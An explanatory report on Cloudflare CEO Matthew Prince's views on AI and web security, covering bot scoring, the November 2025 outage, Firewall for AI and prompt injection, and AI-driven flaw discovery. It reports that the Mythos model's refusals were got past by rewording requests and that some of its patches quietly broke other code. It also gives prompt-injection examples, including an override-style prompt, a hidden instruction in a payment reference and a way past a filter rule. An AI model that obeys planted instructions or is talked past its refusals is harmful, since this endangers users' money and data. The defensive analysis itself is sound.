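# Matthew Prince on AI and Internet Security: Attacks, Defenses and Who Gains More

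## Matthew Prince, Cloudflare and the use of machine learning to detect bots

Matthew Prince is the co-founder and chief executive of Cloudflare, an American company whose network sits between a large share of the world's websites and their visitors. He expects about two years of alarming security disclosures as AI uncovers flaws that have been in software for years. He thinks software will then be safer than before, because AI will have found the old flaws and will write new code with few bugs. He has argued since at least 2024 that defenders have to use AI themselves.

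The first two parts of this view took their current form in December 2026. On December 1, Prince predicted "two years of pretty scary disclosures", as Nolan reported in *‘This isn’t over’* (2026). On December 4, *AI’s cyber security crisis* (Edwards, 2026) quoted him as expecting that announcements of new flaws "will sort of stop" in about two years. The third part is older and comes from Cloudflare's daily work of deciding which visitors a website should let in.

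Prince, born in Utah in 1974, came to that work through law. He studied English literature and minored in computer science at Trinity College in Connecticut, then earned a law degree from the University of Chicago in 2000. The host of a Council on Foreign Relations lecture recalled that Prince then had second thoughts about practicing. He began teaching internet law in 2003 and founded an anti-spam company, Unspam, in response to a new federal law on junk email. With the programmer Lee Holloway, he also created Project Honey Pot, which recorded the internet addresses of bots that collected email addresses from websites. A bot is any program that makes web requests without a person making each one. Prince, Holloway and Michelle Zatlyn, whom Prince knew as a fellow student at Harvard Business School, founded Cloudflare in 2009 and launched it in September 2010.

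Cloudflare can block bots that Project Honey Pot could only record, because its customers' traffic passes through its machines. In September 2026, Prince said the company had equipment in more than 350 cities and sat in front of more than 20% of the web, according to Rijo (2026) in *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human*. If a program attacks two shops, Cloudflare's data may contain traces of both attacks, while each shop would see only its own. Prince also told Nolan that the company often learns of security flaws early because of its position in the network.

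### One request, from visitor to site

When someone opens a page of an online shop that uses Cloudflare, the browser's request goes first to a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests to a website and passes on only those it accepts. Cloudflare (2025) describes how the request moves through this proxy. One layer of software ends the encrypted connection so that the rest of the system can read the request. The core proxy then applies the shop's security settings. A last stage either returns a stored copy of the page or fetches it from the shop's server.

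The core proxy's checks include the web application firewall (WAF), a filter that compares each request with rules and scores and can block it. Suppose the shop's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight to the customer database. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the software's makers did not intend. A thief's exploit, or working method of using the flaw, is a search text that the database treats as a command to list every customer's address. The shop's programmers can remove the flaw with a patch, a change to the code. Until they do, a WAF rule that recognizes such texts can stop the thief's request at the proxy.

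In this case, the text of the request is enough to reveal the attack. Password guessing can't be detected this way because each guess is an ordinary login request, identical in form to a customer's. The only sign of the attack is that a program is sending thousands of these requests, which bot detection is designed to catch.

### How a request gets its score

Cloudflare gives requests a bot score from 1 to 99. A score of 1 means Cloudflare is nearly certain that a program sent the request, and 99 means it is nearly certain that a person did. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* documentation describes how the company's system for large customers calculated the score as of November 2026.

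Cloudflare's machine learning system detects bots using signals that include the request's headers (lines a browser sends with each request, giving details such as the browser's name), characteristics of the visitor's session, and technical traits of the browser. A cookie links each visitor's requests, so that a single odd request does not cause an otherwise normal session to be flagged as a bot.

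Cloudflare runs fixed rules, which it calls heuristics, on every request. The rules compare the request with a database of fingerprints left by known malicious programs, and a confident match gives it a score of 1. When Cloudflare has detected automation but is still checking whether a rule also catches other traffic, it sometimes gives a score of 29. One simple rule gives a score of 1 to any request that omits the header naming its browser. Cloudflare acknowledges that this rule often flags legitimate traffic.

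A trained model that Cloudflare calls Adaptive Intelligence produces most of the scores between 2 and 99. Engineers train it through supervised learning, fitting it to examples labeled with the right answer. The model uses the list of signals to estimate the probability that a visitor is human, and the system converts that probability into the score. It makes most of all bot detections. Cloudflare used to release a new version every few months or years, but now retrains the model more often to keep up with new attacks. Scores therefore shift while site owners' rules stay the same, so Cloudflare advises owners to review their rules from time to time.

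Two further checks are optional. One sends a small, invisible piece of code to the visitor's browser to detect "headless" browsers, which a program controls without a visible window. The other records a baseline of one site's normal traffic and gives outliers a score of 1.

Cloudflare labels a bot score of 1 "automated", 2 to 29 "likely automated" and 30 to 99 "likely human", but a score doesn't block anything until the site's owner writes a rule. The owner chooses which scores to act on and whether to allow the request, block it or issue a challenge, a test the visitor must pass to continue. Cloudflare serves 7.6 billion challenges a day.

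### Where to set the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a shop's login page receives 1,000 attempts in one hour from customers and 9,000 from a thief trying passwords stolen from other websites. Most of the thief's requests come from a crude script and score 1. Others come from better disguised programs, and 500 come through real browsers controlled by a program and score between 30 and 60. A few customers also score low because they use unusual browsers or privacy tools.

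| The owner blocks scores of | Guesses stopped | Guesses let through | Customers locked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 7,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 29 or lower | 8,500 | 500 | 20 |
| 60 or lower | 9,000 | 0 | 120 |

If one guess in 500 succeeds, attackers steal four of the shop's accounts an hour under the lowest threshold and one under the middle threshold. The highest threshold prevents that last theft but locks out another 100 customers. Which is worse depends on the site, and a bank would probably accept more lockouts than a newspaper would. Once the attack ends and the 9,000 guesses stop, the highest threshold blocks only customers, still at 120 an hour. Many owners would do better to block scores of 1 and challenge those from 2 to 29, because a customer wrongly suspected of being a bot can pass a test but can't get past a block.

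Such errors are common. A University of Bamberg study of bot-detection systems found that they mistakenly put "soft blocks" on 7% to 15% of real traffic, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*.

### Defensive AI

In 2024 Prince argued for using machine learning across all of security. On March 4 Cloudflare (2024) announced a set of protections called Defensive AI, and Prince said in the announcement that fighting AI with AI was "now a non-negotiable". The company's press office argued there that defenses treating every customer alike were obsolete because attackers had begun to use AI for phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and for help writing malicious code. In Cloudflare's *Defensive AI* (2024), published the same day, the company's engineers also described attackers using AI tools to generate credible content.

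The proposed remedy was to learn what is normal for each customer. In a statement that also appears in Fierce Network's *Cloudflare expands security capabilities with defensive AI*, Prince spoke of understanding "normal baselines" in a customer's environment. For example, staff at a payroll office might log in during working hours and open a few records each. If one account downloads 40,000 records at three in the morning, the download stands out even though the password was correct and no known fingerprint matches. The Fast Mode reported that Cloudflare aimed the product at attacks on applications, account takeovers, data theft, phishing and threats from a customer's own employees.

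A fixed rule describes an attack that somebody has already seen, and attackers can use AI to easily vary the wording of a message or the form of a program until the rule no longer matches. A baseline describes the customer's normal activity, which an outsider cannot easily observe and so has trouble imitating.

Unusual traffic is often innocent. A sale, a new office or a mention on television can all look like an attack to a system that compares traffic only with last month's pattern. Cloudflare recommends against using its baseline check for bot detection on sites that expect large amounts of traffic from other companies' software. The slogan also obscures a difference in how AI is used, since the attackers' AI in this argument writes text and code, while the defenders' AI mostly sorts traffic into normal and abnormal. The defense would be worth having even if attackers used no AI. "Non-negotiable"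 is a strong word, and Prince sells the product, but the bot-detection system partly supports his claim because the trained model makes most of the detections, though the fixed rules still run on every request.

### The outage of November 18, 2025

Depending on such a model creates its own risk. On November 18, 2025, a faulty data file for bot detection took down much of Cloudflare's network. Prince wrote the company's post-mortem and published it that evening.

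The trained model uses a file listing the traits, or "features", that it should examine in each request. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in its network, so that the model can keep up with attackers who change their methods quickly. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that builds the file then began returning duplicate rows, because it now had access to a second copy of the same tables. The model normally used about 60 features, and the proxy software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, and the software crashed because it had no way of handling the error.

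Visitors to many sites got an error page. For a while the network kept recovering and failing again, because only part of the database had received the change and each new file might be good or bad. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, happened to go down at the same time, and the team first suspected a flood of hostile traffic. The trouble had begun at about 11:20. The team stopped distributing the bad files at 14:24, had most traffic flowing by 14:30, and reached full recovery at 17:06. Prince called it "Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019" and "unacceptable", apologized, and stressed that no attack had caused it.

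Sites on an older version of the proxy stayed up, but every visitor received a bot score of 0, which in Cloudflare's scheme means that the system has not evaluated the request. Sites that blocked every score below 30 therefore turned away large numbers of real people. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change their settings, because the login page depended on another Cloudflare service that had failed.

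The fault was in the system that feeds the model, not in the model's judgments about visitors. Cloudflare updates the whole network every few minutes, which makes the model useful against new attacks but also spread the fault everywhere before anyone understood it. Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own files as strictly as it checks data from outsiders, add more switches for turning off a feature across the network, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors. These repairs are sensible, but they leave machine learning in the path of every request. Customers who avoided the outage by routing visitors around Cloudflare also lost its filter. Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for affected firms, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether there was a plan to undo them. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, noted that Cloudflare had another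 outage on December 5.

### When the bot is a customer's assistant

The use of AI agents is a slower but deeper threat to this method. The bot score estimates whether a person is present, and for years that was a fair stand-in for whether site owners welcomed the visit, with search engines the main exception. Now many people send an agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser. A customer's agent that logs in to check on a delivery may score 1, the same as the thief's script. According to The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"*, Prince treats bots, crawlers and agents as the same thing, with the label depending on whether the speaker approves of it.

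Osmonbekov reports that traditional filters also routinely miss agents that drive an ordinary browser and imitate human behavior. She cites the company HUMAN Security, which measured a 7,851% rise in one year in traffic from agents that act on websites, for instance by clicking links and filling in forms.

Prince predicted that automated traffic would overtake human traffic, but it happened sooner than he expected. In November 2025 he forecast the change for the second half of 2027. In March 2026, at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, he said it would happen by 2027, as Perez reported in *Online bot traffic will exceed human traffic by 2027, Cloudflare CEO says*. He explained that a bot answering someone's question, for example about shopping for a digital camera, can visit far more sites than a person would. According to Rijo, Cloudflare's estimate at that point was the first half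 of 2027. Automated traffic overtook human traffic in May 2026. On June 3 Prince published figures of 57.4% for bots and 42.6% for people, with the comment "Welp, that happened faster than I predicted", which IBM's *The web’s top user?* quotes. In its annual founders' letter of September 27, Cloudflare (2026) described the present as a time when "automated traffic surpasses human activity".

The March forecast was right about the direction but missed the date by more than half a year. Prince now expects automated traffic to be a thousand times human traffic by about 2031, though he adds the "giant caveat" that all his predictions on the subject have been wrong so far.

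Cloudflare's figures count requests for web pages and leave out video streaming, mobile apps, email and the total volume of data, as VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* points out. The French security company Thales, which measures differently, dates the crossover from mostly human to mostly bot traffic to 2023. Detection errors also affect any such count, since an agent that passes for a person is counted as human. The growth in bot traffic is hard to doubt, since several companies have found it with separate data, but the month of the crossover depends on Cloudflare's method as much as on the traffic itself.

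Cloudflare responds by identifying automated visitors as well as detecting them. According to its documentation, it keeps a list of "verified" bots, such as those of search engines, which site owners can exempt from blocking. It has long kept this list, and on September 30, 2026 it extended the idea to agents. *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) announced tools that let site owners see who is visiting, decide who gets in, and charge for access. Prince also campaigns separately for charging for access.

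Knowing a bot's identity lets the shop set a better rule than any threshold. It can admit a known company's shopping agent to the product pages, challenge it at the login page, and keep blocking anonymous scripts. The owner can still refuse verified bots, and one Cloudflare setting blocks AI bots even if they are verified and well behaved. But verification gives influence to whoever keeps the list. On an undated page, Cloudflare describes 93% of bots as "unverified and potentially malicious", which groups a small developer's harmless agent with the password thief.

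Verifying who runs an agent also doesn't show what the agent is being used for. A thief can give stolen passwords to a reputable company's agent and ask it to try them at an online shop, and the login attempts will come from a verified agent. The shop still needs to limit failed logins for every visitor, verified or not.

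## Firewall for AI and the protection of deployed language models

Many websites now contain a language model, an AI system that takes in and produces text, and visitors can attack it by talking to it. Cloudflare (2024) announced Firewall for AI, a filter for these conversations, on March 4 of that year, the same day as Defensive AI. "When new types of applications emerge, new types of threats follow quickly", Prince said in the announcement. He wanted to build security into AI from the start, and he promised that the firewall would let businesses use the technology "while ensuring they are protected".

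The history of databases supports the first part of his argument. An attack like the one on the shop's search box, where a visitor's text runs as a database command, is called SQL injection, after the language many databases use. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on December 8, 2025, that researchers first described these attacks in the 1990s. The attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Better habits came only after a decade of break-ins. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies put language models into most of their applications.

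A year after the launch, Prince's emphasis moved to speed. On March 19, Cloudflare (2025) presented Cloudflare for AI, a suite of products that included the firewall. Prince said that companies resisting AI would disappear, and that the suite supplied the safeguards customers needed to "move as fast as they want in whatever direction". The best argument for this claim is that a company with one filter in front of all its models does not have to wait for every team to build its own. Rick Radinger, an architect at the web-hosting group Newfold Digital, made that point in Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026). He said that most of the group's teams were adding their own safeguards but were moving so fast that gaps were inevitable, and he wanted Cloudflare's filter as a fail-safe. His comment is a testimonial that Cloudflare chose to publish, but the problem he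 described is plausible.

### Why a language model is harder to shield

A banking website accepts a short list of operations, such as showing a balance or making a transfer, and its programmers can check each one. Molteni explained in *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* why this approach fails for language models. People can phrase the same request in countless ways, so a firewall can't rely on comparing it with known attacks. The model may also answer the same prompt differently each time, so one harmless answer doesn't show that the prompt is safe. A banking website keeps its code separate from its customer records, but a model absorbs its training data, which makes it very hard to control what it will repeat.

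A deeper difference is how the two systems treat instructions. A programmer can send a database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command, which fully prevents SQL injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the visitor's words as one continuous text, and it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C points out that nothing inside the model separates instructions from data.

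Prompt injection takes advantage of this with text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of its operator's, for example by getting a shop's chatbot to approve a refund. A model can also leak sensitive data, either because of an injection or, without any attack, by repeating something from the internal documents used to train it. Attackers can also simply overuse a model. Language models are expensive to run, so a flood of long prompts can slow the service for everyone or run up the owner's bill.

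### From prompt to score

Firewall for AI is part of Cloudflare's web application firewall and runs in the same reverse proxy. It can stand in front of any model, whether the model runs on Cloudflare's machines or elsewhere.

The system first has to find the models. In March 2025, engineers at Cloudflare described searching their traffic for the web address format that large AI providers use, which turned up only a few entries. Searching by speed worked better, because language models answer slowly. About 80% of the known model addresses sent data at less than 4 kilobytes per second. But roughly 3% of all responses from the servers behind Cloudflare were just as slow, and the engineers doubted that language models had produced so many. They removed known types of traffic that resembled language models, such as device health checks, and addresses whose replies barely varied in size, such as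 invoice generators. That left about 30,000 addresses, which Cloudflare labeled as language models. This method needs a fair amount of traffic, so it may miss a new chatbot at first.

Next, the firewall looks for the prompt in the request. It recognizes the formats of the main AI providers, and if none matches, it scans the whole request. Cloudflare acknowledges that this can cause false alarms, for instance when a form includes a customer's name that never goes to the model.

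Several detectors then examine the prompt at the same time:

- **Personal data.** Fixed patterns can find a full card number, but they miss a sentence that mentions a Chase card ending in 1111. Cloudflare added a model that recognizes such details in ordinary language.
- **Unsafe topics.** Llama Guard 3, an openly available model trained to classify content, sorts prompts into 13 categories such as hate and self-harm. Owners can add topics of their own, such as questions about competitors.
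- **Prompt injection.** This detector gives each prompt a score from 1 to 99, and a low score means a likely attack.

The firewall also estimates the prompt's length in tokens, according to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields*, so an owner can limit very long prompts. Radwan and Deschamps wrote in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* in August 2025 that each analysis had two seconds to finish, after which the firewall continued with whatever results it had. A prompt that Cloudflare has not scored for injection carries the special value 100, according to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score* page, so a rule that blocks low scores will let it through.

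Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* documentation treats scores of 1 to 19 as a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 as moderate and 50 to 99 as low. As with the bot score, Cloudflare doesn't act on this score until the site's owner writes a rule.

Cloudflare checks replies much less thoroughly. An older WAF feature searches them for fixed patterns, such as card numbers, and for secret keys that programs use as passwords. Radwan and Deschamps called control over replies a major part of their plans, but a year later Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps* documentation still described the new detectors as scanning only incoming requests. If an attacker tricks a chatbot into describing a customer's debts in plain sentences, the older feature will probably miss the leak.

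### A bank's chatbot

Suppose a thief uses a script to send a bank's chatbot a prompt telling it to ignore its instructions and reveal them. The firewall gives this prompt an injection score of 6 (all scores here are invented). A customer then writes, "I got a text telling me to ignore my bank's earlier instructions and move my savings. Is it real?" The question is harmless but worded like an attack, and it scores 27. Next, the thief uses the script to send a subtler order, which scores 24. Finally, the thief types the same order by hand.

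| Prompt | Injection score | Bot score | Rule A: injection score below 20 | Rule B: injection score below 30 | Rule C: injection score below 30 and bot score below 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script, blunt order | 6 | 3 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Customer, question about a scam | 27 | 85 | Let through | Blocked | Let through |
| Script, subtler order | 24 | 3 | Let through | Blocked | Blocked |
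| Thief typing the subtler order | 24 | 80 | Let through | Blocked | Let through |

Rule C, one of Cloudflare's own examples, does not block the customer and stops both of the script's attempts, but a patient thief typing by hand gets past it. The bank could add rule A to stop blunt orders typed by hand too. It could also challenge doubtful prompts instead of blocking them, but a challenge mainly tests whether the visitor is a person, so the thief could pass it.

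The growth of AI agents makes rule C less useful. If the customer has an AI assistant ask the bank the same question, the bot score may be 1, and the bank will then block an innocent question. Cloudflare advises owners to start by only logging prompts that score below about 40, and to review what the rule catches before blocking anything.

### What Cloudflare promised and what it delivered

Little of this existed in March 2024. Large customers on one of Cloudflare's security plans could immediately use rate limiting, which caps how many requests a visitor may send, and the check for sensitive data in replies. Both were already WAF products. Prompt scoring was still in development, and Molteni promised a test version "in the coming months" to everyone running a model on Workers AI, Cloudflare's platform for hosting models. Cloudflare promised in its press release that the firewall would protect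 those customers for free.

The first open beta came a year later, on March 19, 2025. It found language models and detected personal data in prompts, but did not yet detect prompt injection. Cloudflare said in a press release that day that every product in the Cloudflare for AI suite was generally available, while its engineers were inviting customers to join the firewall beta. Prince's statement that the necessary safeguards were in place was therefore premature, at least for this product.

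Cloudflare added unsafe-topic detection on August 26, 2025, and said prompt-injection detection would follow within weeks. By October, its *Firewall for AI (beta)* documentation listed prompt-injection detection. The finished product went on general sale as AI Security for Apps on March 11, 2026, two years after the announcement. Its scoring closely follows Molteni's original design, including the scale from 1 to 99 and the option to combine the score with the bot score. Cloudflare still used the new name in a release note of November 12, 2026, in Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes*.

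Cloudflare has made less progress on its promise of free protection. As of August 24, 2026, it sold prompt scoring only as a paid extra on its Enterprise plan, and its list of plans had no exception for models on Workers AI. Customers on every plan can see for free where their websites use language models, but this doesn't protect the models. In March 2026 the company said it planned to offer all the features on all plans "soon".

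On September 29, 2026, Cloudflare's *Adaptive application security for the AI era* introduced a broader framework that connects finding risks, governing agents, protecting running applications and responding to attacks with AI. AI Security for Apps would fit under finding risks and protecting running applications, since it locates models and filters their live traffic.

### Whether a filter can stop prompt injection

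David C thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and that no product can remove the risk. He is especially wary of filters that block known hostile phrases, because attackers can endlessly reword their attacks. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who understand how their products reduce it.

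Cloudflare's engineers agree with part of this. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* accepts that fixed patterns cannot catch prompt injection, and the company uses language models as detectors instead. These models handle new wording better, but they have to read the hostile text, which may mislead them too. Determined attackers can defeat published filters. Cloudflare presents its filter as one of several layers, alongside the rest of the WAF. This general product description was not a reply to the NCSC, but it is compatible with David C's advice. Prince's 2024 phrase about "ensuring" protection conflicts with that advice.

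A filter that misses some attacks can still be worth having, because it stops crude ones with little effort and its logs can reveal an attacker who is still experimenting. David C recommends watching for these early failed attempts, since attackers usually need several tries to get an injection right.

How much the filter helps depends on its error rates, which Cloudflare's documentation for the injection score doesn't include. Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 prompts a day, of which 50 are attacks, and a filter catches 90% of the attacks but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts. It would stop 45 attacks but also block about 1,000 harmless prompts. A bank might accept that for a chatbot that can move money, but it wouldn't be worthwhile for a chatbot that only gives out opening hours.

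### Text that never passes through the filter

Hostile text can also reach a model through the data it retrieves, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Suppose the bank turns its chatbot into an agent that can read a customer's payments and make transfers. A thief sends the customer one cent and hides an instruction to the agent in the payment's reference line. When the customer asks what she spent this week, her question is harmless and scores well. The agent then fetches the payments from the bank's own records and reads the thief's instruction.

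The firewall checks requests on their way from visitors to the model, so it does not check what the agent later reads from a database, an email or another website. It also skips requests that are not in JSON, a common format for data sent between programs, so it could miss text in an uploaded document. The potential damage grows with what the agent can do. Cloudflare warns that once a model can issue refunds or change accounts, a single malicious prompt becomes "an immediate security incident".

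Data can also leak even when nothing is wrong with the prompt. Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (October 2026) disclosed that a wrong setting had triggered a bug in the software running a language model on the company's own platform. The bug exposed parts of the model's working memory across separate requests. A filter that judges the wording of prompts is not designed to catch such a fault.

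David C mainly recommends limiting what the model can do with ordinary code that it can't bypass. He likes a rule from an online discussion between programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, it should have no more power than that person has. Under this rule, the bank's agent would lose its ability to make transfers as soon as it opened a payment reference written by a stranger. The thief's instruction might still confuse the agent, but it could not move any money.

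The bank's programmers have to build that restriction into the agent, which is closer to security "from the start" than a filter in front of it. The restriction also makes the agent less useful, and may make some products not worth building. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. This contradicts Prince's 2025 claim that safeguards let companies go "in whatever direction" they want. A filter can help a company launch a question-answering chatbot sooner, but it doesn't make it safe to give that chatbot control of customers' money.

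## AI-assisted attacks and the forecast of two bad years

Prince's forecast of two bad years is about the stage when someone discovers a software flaw and works out how to exploit it. Firewalls and bot detection act later, stopping attacks on their way to a website.

### How AI changes an attack

To break into a company through its software, an attacker has to find a vulnerability, check that an outsider can reach it, and write an exploit. Once inside, they have to find something worth stealing. Few people can do this work, and it used to take them weeks. TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026), which drew on a Reuters interview with Prince, reports that the shortage of skilled people now limits attackers much less because one person can set many agents to work on the same code. Prince attributes this change to language models, which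 criminals and security researchers use to search the internet's core software for unknown flaws.

Prince's earlier remarks were less specific. In a 2025 interview on the Masters of Scale podcast, *Blocking AI crawlers to save the internet*, he said that AI tools were making attackers better, though he thought defenders were improving faster. By March 2026, he was saying in another episode, *The internet is breaking. So what's next?*, recorded on stage in Austin, that hackers who had broken into one system could reach a whole company in hours or minutes, when it once took them days.

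Prince's example was Drift, a tool made by Salesloft. He said Russian hackers compromised it and used it to reach most customers of Salesforce, whose software many companies use to track their clients. The hackers then lost several days trying to understand how Salesforce worked. Prince thinks that with AI, they would now learn this much faster and do far more harm. This is a plausible guess, but the attack is not evidence that AI has made attacks faster.

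Cloudflare's first annual threat report offers something closer to evidence. In its March 3 announcement, Cloudflare (2026) described attackers using language models to map networks, develop exploits and create deepfakes. One attacker used AI to help locate valuable data, and went on to compromise hundreds of companies that shared the same online software. Cloudflare did not name the victims in the announcement, which makes it hard to judge how much of the damage was due to AI. The report's main theme was that attackers are shifting from breaking in to logging in, which doesn't require an undiscovered flaw. For instance, North Korean operatives used deepfakes and false papers to get hired.

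Cloudflare's press office announced that the barrier to sophisticated crime had "collapsed", but its engineers are more measured. In *Defend against frontier cyber models*, published on June 9, 2026, they explained that an intruder with a strong model still has to get in, move between systems and take the data out. The model makes each attempt faster and allows many more attempts. Against a well-defended target, it has to keep probing and often produces more detectable activity than a careful person would.

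### What Cloudflare learned from Mythos

The engineers based this partly on their own tests. In spring 2026 Anthropic invited Cloudflare to try Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and Cloudflare ran it on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 18, describes the results.

Mythos was best at combining small flaws. A flaw in how a program reuses memory may look minor, but an attacker might use it to read and overwrite data, then redirect the program, and finally control the machine. Other leading models found many of the same flaws and described them well, but did not combine them. Mythos could also prove that a flaw was real by writing code to trigger it and running that code in a test environment. When nothing happened, it revised its theory. Security teams leave many low-severity flaws unrepaired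 for years, and these become dangerous when a model can combine them.

Its weaknesses were mostly practical:

- **False alarms.** A model asked to find flaws will report some whether or not they exist. Mythos produced fewer doubtful reports than earlier models, but people still had to sort through them. Programs in older languages such as C, which leave memory management to the programmer, caused more false alarms.
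- **Coverage.** One agent working alone could usefully examine perhaps a tenth of a percent of a large repository before running out of room for what it had read. Cloudflare instead ran about fifty agents at once on narrow tasks. A separate agent tried to disprove each finding, and others traced whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside.
- **Refusals.** The model declined to study one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another case it confirmed several serious flaws but refused to write a demonstration exploit until someone reworded the request. Cloudflare concluded that such refusals are too inconsistent to keep the model out of criminal use.
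- **Repairs.** When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the flaw but quietly broke something else.

The tests support Prince's claim that AI reduces the need for skilled labor, but Cloudflare's own experts had to build an elaborate system around Mythos. Criminals would need a similar system to search at that scale, although the model itself helped Cloudflare's team improve theirs. Cloudflare did not publish how many flaws the model found or how many of its reports were wrong, so outsiders can't compare its performance with a human team's.

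### The two-year forecast

Cloudflare lists a June 2026 CNBC interview with Prince under a headline in which he expects security companies to be busier than ever "in the next two years". In October he told Reuters to expect "a couple years" in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling", as TechSpot reported. *Cloudflare-CEO warnt vor jahrelangem KI-Sicherheitschaos* (Zouhoum, 2026) dates the Reuters report to October 23 and gives the period as one or two years. Prince also said that Cloudflare already knew of "a bunch of additional severe vulnerabilities" in other critical software, but he did not name the programs.

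On November 5 Prince told investors to expect serious threats for the next two years and said six severe flaws had recently become public, according to DoNews' *Cloudflare CEO预警* (2026), an automatically generated summary of Cloudflare's earnings call. He mentioned two years again when speaking to Nolan on December 1.

Prince forecast two bad years in both the June and December interviews, which moved the predicted end from June 2028 to December 2028. Six months is a small change for such a round number, and he may never have meant an exact date. But if the end always stays two years away, the forecast can't be proved wrong. The fairest test is to check at the end of 2028, the end date implied by the December interview, whether severe disclosures have become rare.

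The first half of the forecast, that disclosures would surge, already has support. By September 2026 the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog, had recorded 60,475 vulnerabilities for the year, against 48,185 in all of 2025, according to a Cloudflare press release. The monthly rate has nearly doubled, and figures from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also show a rise. These totals count trivial flaws along with dangerous ones, so they are a poor measure of how frightening each week will be.

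Prince's company, Cloudflare, profits when people believe his forecast. Its revenue rose 39% in the third quarter, the fastest growth in nearly four years, and MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) attributed the rise to demand for protection against AI-driven attacks. But the company learns of flaws early, which gives him information that most forecasters lack.

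### PHP2Shell

The October forecast came two days after the disclosure of PHP2Shell, a set of critical flaws in PHP that allowed remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run commands on someone else's server. PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages when visitors request them. By some estimates, about 70% of the world's websites use it, including the many built with the publishing software WordPress.

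Researchers at two security companies, Wiz and Calif, were among those who found them. Wiz used language models in the search and said the models were critical to making the work practical. TechSpot quoted the company as writing that they allowed its team to "develop and adapt working exploits across multiple applications in hours". Wiz also concluded that complicated code may no longer be safer just because few people can understand it.

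People who find such a flaw usually keep it secret while the software's makers prepare a patch, because a public warning without a patch would help only attackers. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, helped plan before this patch came out. But Amazon said that attackers began probing sites four days before the disclosure on October 21, before a patch was available (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The attackers may have learned of the flaws from someone who knew the secret or found them independently, perhaps with the same kinds of tools.

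Prince posted Cloudflare's counts on X a few hours after the disclosure. The company had seen thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the 10 hours before the disclosure, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the time he posted.

On October 22, authorities in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen an attempt to exploit the flaws succeed. A day earlier, the American cybersecurity agency CISA had said it had not seen exploitation. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German agency BSI, said the flaws seemed "a little bit more complicated than expected to exploit" and that his agency had expected attackers to move much faster. Ryan Austin, a researcher at Calif who helped find the flaws, did not think exploitation had become widespread. But the researcher Matt Suiche said his team at the startup Tolmo had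 built a working exploit in less than a day, which suggests that other skilled people could too.

Both accounts can be true, because an attempt is only a request that looks like an attack. If one attacker's program sends 20 versions of an exploit to each of 100,000 websites, that makes two million attempts. Some sites don't use PHP, others have installed the patch, and a firewall blocks the requests to many of the rest. An exploit may also fail because it was written for different site settings. Some recorded attempts may come from researchers checking which sites are still vulnerable. Prince's numbers measure how quickly people tried to use the flaws, and he didn't claim that they had succeeded.

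The officials' statements are also limited, because they came within about a day of the disclosure and a careful intruder can stay hidden for much longer. On October 25 TechSpot still described the harm as websites going offline while their operators rushed to install the patch. These included government sites and the game store GOG, and in Japan banks and airlines took services down. Much of the known harm therefore came from the emergency response, so PHP2Shell fits Prince's description of how such weeks will feel better than it fits a prediction of mass break-ins.

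### Buying time before the patch

Some security teams are responding by trying to install patches within two hours of a disclosure, according to Cloudflare, whose engineers think many of them will regret it. A company that needs a day to test that a patch doesn't break anything can meet that target only by skipping the test. Skipping it is risky, as the faulty repairs written by Mythos show.

Cloudflare, Prince's company, favors virtual patching, in which a firewall rule blocks attacks on a flaw until programmers can fix it. Its engineers say a finished rule reaches the whole network in under 30 seconds. Cloudflare traditionally aimed to write a rule within 12 hours of a demonstration of the exploit appearing, but it now considers that too slow.

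The best way to save those hours is to know about the flaw in advance. For an earlier flaw called React2Shell, Cloudflare had a rule in place hours before the official advisory. DoNews reported that the company has arranged with several AI labs and security firms to receive details of unpublished flaws. This can protect millions of sites whose owners have never heard of the problem. However, it also means that more people know about each flaw before it is published, and attackers may start before the public announcement anyway, as PHP2Shell showed.

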